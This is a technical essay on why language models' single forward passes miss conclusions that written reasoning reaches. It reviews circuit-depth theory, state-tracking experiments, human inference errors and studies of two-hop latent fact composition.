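These results come from 2025 models on tasks designed to cause trouble, and Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. But reasoning can also cause errors on ordinary benchmarks. Ballon and colleagues found that 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions were answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since each question has only four options. Luck is less likely to explain Wang and Zhu's results on MATH-500, where the share of correct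 continuations by Qwen3-32B fell from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% nine-tenths of the way through. A trace can go wrong in many ways, including by stating a false fact and building on it.

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, derive when this should happen in a model simple enough to solve. The prompt contains examples of a linear relationship, and the task is to estimate its unknown weights w. Training teaches a small attention network to estimate them in one step. At inference, the network applies the same step repeatedly, writing each estimate into the prompt. After t steps, the remaining error is

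w − ŵₜ = (I − A S/α)ᵗ w

Here S summarizes the inputs in the prompt, α is the number of examples per unknown weight, and A is a matrix fixed by training. Each step is a learned correction based on how badly the current estimate fits the examples. The process is per-instance optimization with an amortized update rule, and the single pass is its first step.

The same flaw in A enters at every step, so its effect can compound. Suppose the error has two parts, of size 1 and 0.1, and each step halves the first but multiplies the second by −1.1. The total squared error starts at 1.01 and falls to 0.025 after four steps as the first part shrinks. It then rises as the second part grows, and by step 25 it is higher than at the start.

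In the full theory, the outcome depends on how many tasks the network trained on and how many examples the prompt contains:

- With enough of both, the error falls exponentially toward zero. At the exact threshold for the number of training tasks, it falls only polynomially.
- With enough training tasks but fewer examples than unknown weights, the error levels off. If there are half as many examples as unknowns, it never falls below half its starting value, even with unlimited training. The missing information is not in the prompt, and reasoning cannot recover it.
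- With too few training tasks, the error eventually grows. If there are two examples per unknown and no noise, the formula puts the threshold at 3.5 training tasks per unknown.

Below the threshold, the best number of steps increases as training approaches the threshold. Experiments with more flexible attention networks showed the same broad patterns. The theory covers linear regression, with reasoning steps that are numerical estimates rather than written sentences, so it does not show that language models overthink for this reason. But it shows that a process can get worse with more steps and still be optimization. Ordinary gradient methods also diverge when the step size is too large.

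### What a negative gap means

If reasoning lowers accuracy, subtracting the loss after reasoning from the loss of the single pass gives a negative number. Since a true amortization gap is never negative, this number means only that the reasoned answer was not the best one. For any class of questions, the two quantities are related as follows:

single-pass loss − best loss = (single-pass loss − reasoned loss) + (reasoned loss − best loss)

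The left-hand side is the gap in the broad sense, if "best" means the best answer that the same information allows. The first bracket is the improvement from reasoning, which experiments measure. The second is the error that remains after reasoning. It is never negative, so the measured improvement is a lower bound on the gap, just as a search that stops too early underestimates an encoder's gap.

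On the fruit-counting questions, Claude Opus 4's single pass was nearly perfect. Its gap was therefore close to zero, and the later errors came from the reasoning. On a harder task, reasoning might correct some answers and spoil as many others, so measured accuracy would stay the same even if the gap was large.

Extended reasoning does not reliably move toward the best answer, which weakens the account of it as per-instance optimization. The claim that a single pass falls short is less affected. To get a tighter lower bound on that shortfall, researchers can try several lengths of reasoning and use the one with the lowest loss. They should choose the length on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another, because picking the best length separately for each question would use knowledge of the right answer.

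## Which conclusions should a single pass miss if the account is right?

If every shortfall of a single pass counts as an amortization gap, the account fits any wrong answer. To be testable, it must predict which questions a model will get wrong when it answers immediately. The four causes of an encoder's gap help because each suggests different questions that the model should get wrong.

### Four predictions

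Poor training coverage should make a model fail on rare kinds of inference, even short ones. For example, finding the letter three places before N takes as many steps as finding the letter three places after it, but training text contains fewer examples of the backward version because people recite the alphabet forward far more often. If coverage is the problem, the model should get the backward question wrong more often.

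Rare questions hardly affect the average loss, as with the unusual patients in the encoder example. Suppose one kind of question makes up a millionth of the training examples and the network loses 2 nats on each. That adds 0.000002 nats to the average loss. If the same weights could instead save 0.003 nats on each question of a kind a thousand times as common, the average loss would fall by 0.000003 nats, so training would favor the common kind.

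The coverage prediction would be false if common kinds of inference did no better than rare ones with the same number of steps, or if a large amount of extra training on a rare kind left its gap unchanged. To test this, researchers need to measure or control how rare a kind of inference is. If they call it rare because the model fails at it, no result could refute the prediction.

A network that is too shallow should fail on calculations with many steps that each need the result of the one before, however much training it has had on them. Adding a thousand numbers is also a long calculation, but it should be less of a problem because many of the additions can be done at the same time. This prediction would be wrong if errors did not increase with the number of dependent steps, or if more training let the same network succeed with any number of them.

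If a model fails because its input lacks information, a cue that supplies the information should fix the failure. For example, someone who asks what time it is in Georgia might mean the country or the US state, and one extra word settles it. If the answer is still wrong once the prompt includes everything relevant, something other than missing input is at least part of the cause. The cue must not do any of the computation for the model. Giving a model the result of the first half of a calculation also helps, but it does so by shortening the calculation.

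A network that generalizes poorly should succeed on the cases it was trained on and fail on new ones of the same form, even if that kind of inference is common in training. Its method works only for the trained cases, much as a child who has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 may be stuck at 13 × 14. Equal accuracy on trained and new cases, matched for length and difficulty, would rule out poor generalization.

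On the narrow reading of the account, a single pass should fail mainly because of problems with coverage and generalization. The main rival explanation is limited depth, which has the most developed theory.

### Five cups and a long list of moves

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first and second cups, then the second and third, gives BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The task is to name which of the 120 possible arrangements results from a long list of rearrangements.

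A person would update the arrangement after every move. Because the order of the moves matters, there is no obvious way to skip ahead. It is much easier to move the minute hand of a clock forward by 12 minutes, then 45, then 20, since only the total matters and one can add the numbers in any order.

Complexity theorists study such tasks with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that combine bits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count within a few steps.

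Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 threshold circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to give each position its own number. An attention layer takes weighted averages over the tokens so far. Threshold circuits can do arithmetic of that precision, including a sum over all tokens, in a fixed number of steps. The rest of the layer handles each token separately. Stacking 28 layers multiplies the circuit depth of one layer by 28, but a longer prompt makes the circuit wider without making it deeper.

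Tracking the cups seems to need more than this. The best-known parallel method combines neighboring moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It takes ten rounds for 1,024 moves and twenty for about a million, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. This puts the task in the class NC1, whose circuits have logarithmic depth and gates with at most two inputs.

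Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-cup task is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a list of moves of five cups. If TC0 circuits could track the cups at every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. The argument fails for four cups, because the rearrangements of four objects can be split into stages that need only counting. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses Barrington's result to choose its test problem.

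### Is the separation proved?

The argument therefore assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, which nearly all theorists believe. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still stated as an assumption that the two classes differ, and *Learning to Read Events* called this a standard conjecture.

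The most relevant recent result is Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year so far, but explains that it gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. None of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science papers in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has a title that mentions separating TC0 from NC1.

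Under a stricter assumption about precision, the limit on a single pass can be proved without relying on a conjecture. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) fix the number of bits used for each value and let the network's width grow slowly with the input. This puts a single pass in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Tracking two cups as someone swaps them poses the same problem, because the cups are out of order exactly when the number of swaps is odd.

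The more serious limitation is that these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. They don't give the length at which a particular network fails. If each round of pairing took two layers, a 28-layer network could in principle combine 2¹⁴, or 16,384, moves in one pass. A question with three or four steps is far below that limit, so the theorems alone can't explain why a model fails on it.

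### What written steps add

If a model writes down the new arrangement after every move, each pass only has to combine the latest arrangement with the next move. The number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of moves, but no single pass does anything difficult. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) restates a more general theorem by Li and colleagues, which says that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute whatever a circuit with about T gates can.

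Very short reasoning adds much less. Xu and Sato note that if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the model stays within TC0. In the cups example, that would be like allowing ten written tokens for a thousand moves and eleven for two thousand.

A looped transformer can also add depth without writing text, by feeding the output of its layers back through the same layers. Xu and Sato prove that the number of loops it needs is proportional to the calculation's depth, whereas the number of written steps in their construction is proportional to the calculation's size. For example, combining 1,024 moves in pairs has a depth of ten rounds and a size of 1,023 combinations.

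Looped layers and filler tokens offer another test of the depth explanation. If a single pass falls short because it lacks depth, training a network to loop its layers should help, even though the network writes nothing. Meaningless filler tokens should not help, because they allow more parallel work but add no sequential steps.

### What trained networks do

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup task that uses the 60 arrangements reachable by an even number of swaps. Networks that wrote down the current arrangement as they went reached 100% accuracy at every length up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced what they had written, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, about the 1.67% expected from random guessing.

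He and colleagues say that no shallow circuit can do better than guessing on this task once the list is long enough. This claim depends on the same unproved separation. The task is in NC1, so proving the claim without assumptions would also prove that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Networks that wrote nothing could follow only a limited number of moves, and deeper networks could follow more, as the depth explanation predicts. Networks with two layers tracked about the first 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. A weak training signal is unlikely to explain the limit, because training had given the networks the correct arrangement after every move.

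Even so, the networks may not have used all their depth. Combining moves in pairs would let a network square its reach each time its depth doubled, from 8 moves to 64, but the four-layer network reached only 30.

Other results in the same paper are harder to explain by depth. One task also has 60 possible states, but a shallow circuit can solve it at any length. Counting narrows the answer to four states, and choosing among them takes a cleverer method. At 128 moves, the networks that wrote nothing before answering were right a quarter of the time, as if they had counted and then guessed among the four. He and colleagues conclude that training did not find the rest of the solution, which in the terms used for encoders means that the function class was adequate but the weights were poor.

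In another experiment, the networks wrote down only every k-th arrangement, so each pass had to combine k moves. Accuracy stayed at chance unless they wrote down every arrangement. With the right training, a four-layer network can track about 30 moves in a pass, so too little depth can't explain the failure when k is small.

The results for large language models are even clearer evidence against depth as the explanation. He and colleagues described the task to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and included a table of each rotation's effect in the prompt. With full reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right on 62% of lists with four rotations and 29% of lists with eight. Without reasoning, no model exceeded 3% at any length from 4 to 16. The models did just as badly on a task equivalent to the minute hand, which needs only counting.

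He et al. say this agrees with their theory. But four rotations is half of what a two-layer network can track, and Qwen3-32B is far deeper. Poor coverage in the training data seems the more likely cause, since ordinary text rarely requires following unfamiliar names through a large table. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the large models, because the small networks had learned the effect of every move during training, while Qwen3 had to look each one up in the prompt.

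Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on ordinary mathematics problems. When He et al. replaced the finished reasoning of four open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with filler, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model solved the most problems without its reasoning, about a third, but it gained no less from reasoning than the others did. These losses could come from depth, coverage or both.

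*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* makes a better comparison by training different architectures on the same kinds of data, short programs with 8 to 256 variable assignments. Transformers with 275 million parameters did not fully learn programs that swap variables, even at the lengths they trained on. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a running state at each token, learned them perfectly at those lengths. Coverage was about the same for both, so the difference must come from the architecture, either because transformers lack the sequential depth or because training has more trouble finding a solution in them.

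In the same experiments, transformers also failed to generalize to longer versions of the easiest programs, in which each variable receives a value once and keeps it. They learned these programs well at the trained lengths. Transformers without position information got worse as soon as the programs became longer, while those with a standard method of encoding position stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the trained length. Depth does not explain the failure, because even a low-precision transformer can in principle solve this task at every length. *Learning to Read Events* describes earlier work in which networks similarly learn shortcuts that work at training lengths and fail beyond them.

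### A test on people

Psychologists have already tested a version of the coverage prediction on people, who misjudge probabilities in two opposite ways. In an example from Ward Edwards, a bag is equally likely to hold 70% or 30% red chips, and someone draws 8 red chips and 4 blue ones. The probability that the bag is mostly red is about 97%, but people typically say 70% to 80%. Psychologists call this underreaction to evidence conservatism.

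Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the opposite error. They showed people personality sketches from a pool of engineers and lawyers and asked how likely the person described in each was to be an engineer. They told one group that 70% of the pool were engineers and another that 30% were. The average answers were 55% and 50%, so the groups almost ignored the difference in base rates.

Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, explain both errors with one mechanism. They propose that the brain has a recognition model, or encoder, for questions about probability. Experience tunes its parameters φ as follows:

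choose φ to minimize Σ P(x) KL(q_φ(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)) over all questions x

Here P(x) is how often a person meets question x. A recognition model with unlimited capacity could be accurate on every question, but one with limited capacity does best, on average, by being accurate on common questions even if that makes it less accurate on rare ones.

An extreme case shows how this could cause both errors. Suppose a doctor's recognition model has room for only one number, either the base rate of flu or the strength of a test result. It is better to keep the base rate in a clinic where that rate swings widely between seasons and the tests are nearly useless, and better to keep the test result where the base rate hardly changes and the tests are good.

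Both doctors now see the same new patient. The base rate of flu is 30%, and the patient's test result is nine times as likely with flu as without it, so the probability that the patient has flu is 79%. The first doctor ignores the test and says 30%, while the second ignores the base rate and says 90%.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this idea by varying the mix of questions people saw. Participants judged which urn a ball had come from, using both a base rate and the evidence of the draw. The base rate was usually more informative than the evidence for some participants and less informative for others. As predicted, people underused whichever source had been less informative. The paper also applies the theory to memory effects, belief bias and the variability of people's answers.

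This is good evidence that the mix of questions affects people's errors. It is weaker evidence for a recognition model with limited capacity, because people may instead have learned which cue to attend to. A better test would be to give the same people time and paper to work out their answers. If the errors come from a quick learned mapping, this should remove most of them.

The theory has not settled the debate about base rates. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) still saw little empirical support for a cohesive theory of base-rate neglect that could explain longer-term and real-world beliefs. They studied a formal model in which people underweight their prior beliefs as they update, so the order of the evidence affects what they end up believing.

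Suppose each new bead moves a person's log odds by one unit, up for red and down for blue, but only 80% of the previous log odds survive each update. Two red beads followed by two blue ones leave the person at −0.65, and the opposite order leaves them at +0.65. The correct value is zero in both cases. Such discounting is compatible with learning to infer, since past experience might determine how much people discount their earlier beliefs. But a fixed habit of discounting would explain order effects even if the mix of questions played no role.

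The learning-to-infer explanation depends on both limited capacity and an uneven mix of questions. Larger language models trained on the same mix should therefore show a smaller difference in performance between common and rare kinds of inference of equal length. If the difference stayed the same as models grew, limited capacity would be a poor explanation for it.

### Telling the explanations apart

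Written reasoning can help whether the problem is coverage or depth, because it can break a rare inference into familiar steps or a long one into short steps. Most experiments compare a model's accuracy with and without reasoning, but this comparison can't distinguish the two problems. Varying the training mix and the number of layers separately is more informative.

The model may also be missing knowledge, meaning a general fact it never learned, such as how often flu causes fever. This is easy to confuse with missing input, which is a detail of the particular case, such as one patient's lab result. Asking the model for the relevant facts one at a time can reveal missing knowledge, provided it can recall what it has stored.

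The table shows the results to expect if only one explanation applies and nothing else is wrong. Every row describes a single pass except the one on written reasoning.

| Observation | Poor coverage | Limited depth | Missing input | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inference of a rare kind, with all facts known and stated details complete | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
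| Long serial inference of a well-practiced kind, with facts and details complete | Succeeds | Fails beyond a length that depends on the number of layers | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Much more training on the same kind of inference, with no new facts | Repairs the failure | Does not help beyond that length | Does not help | Does not help |
| More layers, with the same training data | Helps little | Extends the length at which the model succeeds | Does not help | Does not help |
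| Written reasoning, without looking anything up | Helps if each step is familiar | Helps if the number of steps grows with the problem | Does not help | Does not help |
| Adding the missing detail of the case to the prompt | No detail is missing | No detail is missing | Repairs the failure | Does not help |
| Asking for each relevant general fact separately | Correct | Correct | Correct | At least one is wrong |

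## Which combinations of known facts do single passes fail to draw?

A two-hop question such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" takes two lookups. The first must produce the middle item, Steven Spielberg, before the second can find his birth year. Two dependent steps should fit easily into a network with dozens of layers, so these questions are a good test of whether single passes fail because of poor training coverage or limited depth.

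### What a fair test has to rule out

A wrong answer shows a failure to combine two facts only if the model knows both. Suppose a model knows 80% of directors and 80% of birth years, independently of each other. It then lacks at least one fact for 36% of questions, and being better at combining facts would not help with those. Researchers therefore ask about each fact separately and keep only the questions for which the model gets both right. Many failures remain. On *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-hop questions, models answering directly got only about 60% of the full questions right, even when they had answered every component question correctly.

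A model can also answer correctly without combining the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it gets the answer without using the year. They exclude questions whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in training text. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use an easier check and delete part of the question. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they drop the question because the model doesn't need to know who performed the song. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, reports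 that performance falls to about a third once researchers remove such shortcuts.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. For one of their two tests they built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations such as director, founder and father. To block shortcuts, they removed any chain in which the database directly linked two items that weren't neighbors in the chain. They kept 200 chains of each length and asked about them in three ways:

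- **From memory.** The prompt contained only the question. A chain counted for a model only if the model had answered a separate question about each of its facts correctly.
- **From the prompt.** The prompt stated the facts but gave every person and thing an invented name, so memory was no use. It also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations.
- **From both.** The prompt stated the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

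With the facts in the prompt, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. From memory, the same models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact. Three dependent lookups can therefore fit into one pass through these networks, so a shortage of layers alone does not explain their failures on two-hop questions from memory. It could still contribute, because recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding it in the prompt.

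Longer chains are better evidence for a depth limit. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81%, 58% and 29% at four, five and six, and the other two models dropped to chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy fell faster than it would if every join were equally likely to fail. If the best model's 64% applied independently to each of the three joins in a four-hop chain, it would get 26% right, more than double the best actual score. Later joins must be harder than earlier ones, as they would be if the pass ran out of layers. But text that combines four facts is also much rarer than text that combines two, so coverage also predicts a steep decline.

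Giving the facts under their real names raised six-hop accuracy to 36–71%, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models using both sources. Some of the gain may come from shortcuts that the invented names had blocked, since a familiar starting point narrows the plausible answers.

Their other test shows that accuracy depends on more than the number of hops. The prompt lists the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, which have two-letter labels and an average of three links each. The same three models named a direct neighbor of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. A random guess should be right about 14% of the time in such a network. These models had perfect scores on two-hop Wikidata chains in the prompt. Those chains are easier to follow because each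 relation has a name and leads to a single answer. The models' training data also probably included far more text about people and their relatives than lists of paired letters.

Models have to learn to combine facts even when those facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of text. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and then asked a question that required linking the two. Guessing gets a third right, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% on the shortest prompts but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added. The task takes only two steps and these models have 32 layers, so a lack of suitable training is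 a likelier cause than a lack of depth. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning over the prompt from early in pretraining.

### Teaching a model two new facts

With real facts, it is hard to be certain that a model never saw the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 trios of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. For 450 trios, the training data included the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, answered both with and without reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

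The four models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all four scored at chance on the 243 held-back questions. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was no more probable than a city taken from another question, so these two didn't have even a partial answer.

The result changed when one of the facts was real. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then had to name the creator of that person's favorite language. It had learned Scala's creator during pretraining. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly in a single pass. It had learned only about 65% of the real facts involved, so it combined the two facts in at most about three out of ten cases where it had learned both.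 Even this low rate shows that a single pass can combine facts learned separately, because no training text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator.

Llama 3 8B also had some success combining two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. The training-document result is less informative, because the model can learn to associate a person directly with a city from a document that mentions them in that order. Depth can't explain any of these contrasts, since the network and the number of hops stayed the same.

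### People who never appear in a composition

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, so they controlled everything the models read. Each person had six attributes, such as birthday and employer, plus one friend and one enemy. After training on single facts alone, a model recalled them 97% of the time but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

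Karmim and colleagues next added sentences that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." These sentences covered only half the people. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own half, so nobody in the other half appeared in a combined sentence. The researchers tried nine formats, some in plain sentences and some in structured records, and then fine-tuned each model on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the people in the first half. The best format scored 76% on questions about the remaining quarter, but every format scored 1–2% on questions about people from the other half.

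The 76% is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. The sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend already states the answer to a two-hop question, so a model could answer correctly by recalling that sentence. Two other results also weaken the case for composition. Sentences that also named the friend left accuracy at 2% when used alone, and no format raised three-hop accuracy above 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

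This complicates the coverage explanation. In most formats, composed material made up 70% of each training batch, so two-hop inference was common in training. The models failed on the other 50,000 people because what they had learned did not generalize. Without the composed sentences, GPT-2 models with two and three times as many layers also scored 1% on those people.

### Finding the middle item too late

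Biran and colleagues proposed an influential explanation after looking inside six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. When a model correctly completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they find that it usually goes through three stages:

1. Early layers work out that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon.
2. Middle layers carry this information to the last word of the prompt.
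3. Later layers look up Lennon's spouse.

Suppose the fact about Lennon's spouse sits in layers 8 to 12 of a 32-layer network, but the network identifies Lennon only at layer 15. The pass has already gone through the layers that hold the fact and cannot return to them. Written reasoning solves this problem because once the model has written "John Lennon", the next pass begins at the first layer with his name as input.

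Biran and colleagues tested when a model had identified Lennon by copying its internal state at a given layer into another prompt that asked for a description, then checking whether the model named him. When the final answer was wrong, this method still recovered the middle item in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model, so the first lookup had often worked. In LLaMA 3 8B, the middle item appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. But the delay was slight in LLaMA 2 7B, and the middle item appeared slightly earlier in failed cases in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, so late identification can't fully explain the failures.

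They also copied the state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there, so the model ran through some of its layers twice. This produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failed questions. That figure is generous, because a 32-layer network has hundreds of pairs of layers to copy between, and a question counted as repaired if any pair worked. But the copying adds no facts, so the models must already have had much of what they needed.

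Some evidence also suggests that networks tend to retrieve facts late. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks of 44 and 88 layers on synthetic biographies. Stored facts did not reach half their final readability until 81–99% of the way through the layers, which leaves little room for a second lookup. The timing depends on training, though. In looped networks trained to produce the answer after every loop instead of only the last, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop.

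Balesni and colleagues give two arguments that the order of storage is not the sole cause. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%, but it is at chance. They also forced the right order by training layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B on the facts needed first and layers 12–24 on those needed second, and the model still could not combine them. They suspect a mismatch between the two roles of the middle item. "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input, and an internal representation that works for one may not work for the other.

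Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a different challenge in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle item at layer 5.6, so the model can hardly have worked through the chain in order. They saw no such reversal for two-hop questions, which fits the three stages that Biran and colleagues describe. They propose that models recall many related facts at once and then pick out an answer.

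Shortcuts may account for some of these early answers. When Llama 3 8B knew every single fact a question required, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions, calculated from the counts Liu and colleagues report. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov and colleagues removed chains with direct links between distant items, and much larger models correctly answered at most 12% of four-hop questions from memory. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

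The late-lookup explanation involves both depth and coverage. Layers run in a fixed order, so once a network has worked out who a description such as "the performer of Imagine" refers to, it can't look up a fact about him stored in an earlier layer. But the network could keep a second copy of the fact in its later layers, and training would favor this if the text often called for the fact after such a description.

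### Closing the gap in small networks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested what kind of training a network needs to combine two facts it knows. They trained eight-layer transformers on an artificial world of 2,000 items and 40,000 facts. Training included every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts appeared in two-hop examples. With the other 5% held out of those examples, the researchers could vary each half of a question separately. The table compares an ordinary network with a looped one that runs the same four layers twice.

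| Facts that had appeared in two-hop training examples | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Both, but not in this combination | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| The second only | Improved late in training | 97% |
| The first only | Near chance | 97% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network's success depends on whether the *second* fact has appeared in compositions. Zhang and colleagues trace this to how the layers split the work. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must look up the second fact, and they were trained to do this only for facts that appeared second in two-hop examples. As a check, the researchers used a linear formula to predict the network's final internal state from its state at layer 5. The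 predictions were almost perfect for single facts and much less accurate for two-hop questions.

This could explain the puzzling result with invented facts. The fact about Scala's creator came from pretraining, where other text may well have used it as the second step of an inference. Facts about invented spouses' birth cities had never been used that way, except in the trios whose two-hop answers were in the training data. If this is right, a model should also fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one. The result for Karmim and colleagues' held-out people is consistent with this explanation too, since none of the facts about them had ever been used as a second step.

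The looped network succeeds without extra depth, since running four layers twice takes as many steps as running eight layers once. Looping helps because the layers that store the single facts also handle the second lookup. On natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, looped GPT-style networks scored 79% when only the first fact had appeared in two-hop examples and 66% when neither had, so looping also helps with real facts but doesn't fully solve the problem.

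Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap without looping. They kept an ordinary eight-layer network and changed only how the training data presented single facts. Each fact also appeared with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position where the second lookup takes place in a two-hop question. The network eventually answered two-hop questions correctly even when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training example, while the same network trained on the original data stayed near zero accuracy.

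Three further runs narrowed down what the network needs in order to combine facts. When Venuto and Venuto removed all two-hop examples, it could not combine any. When they used the new format only for the facts held out of compositions, it still did not combine those facts. When they used the format for all the other facts but only some of the held-out ones, it improved partially, and not at all in a larger version of the task. The network apparently needs to learn the two-hop method from some facts and to see the remaining facts in the same form.

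Of these experiments, this one most directly supports the narrow reading of the amortization account, because different training examples removed the failure while the number of layers and the facts stayed the same. It also refines the idea of coverage. Karmim and colleagues' models were trained on plenty of two-hop sentences and still failed on new people, so having many examples of an inference is not enough. The fact also has to appear in a form that trains the layers that will need it. The main limitation is scale, since the main experiments used an artificial world of only 200 items, and nobody knows in advance which facts a general-purpose model will need as second steps.

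### Longer chains

Massoli and colleagues also studied looped networks trained on chains of up to 13 or 22 facts stored in the weights. Each network repeats a block of four layers. These networks do follow the chain. The middle items became readable in chain order as the loops proceeded. On ten-hop questions, replacing the representation of one middle item at a single position redirected the items after it and the final answer. Replacing it with the same item's representation from a question that reached it by a different route left the answer unchanged in over 99.5% of cases.

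One network reached 80% accuracy on six-hop chains after two loops (eight layers) and on twelve-hop chains after five (twenty layers). Longer chains need more depth, but a suitably trained network can do two hops in very few layers. Large language models face a harder task, because this network's vocabulary had only 217 symbols, and Massoli and colleagues found in biography experiments that storing more facts pushes retrieval into later loops.

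Coverage also gets worse as chains grow. If every item has 20 facts, as in Zhang and colleagues' artificial world, there are 400 two-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop questions per item. Pan and colleagues describe work in which the training data needed for single-pass reasoning grew exponentially with the number of hops, although teaching short chains before long ones considerably reduced the amount needed.

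Large commercial models have improved at multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions correctly without reasoning, while GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failures to combine facts. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted replies that showed any reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

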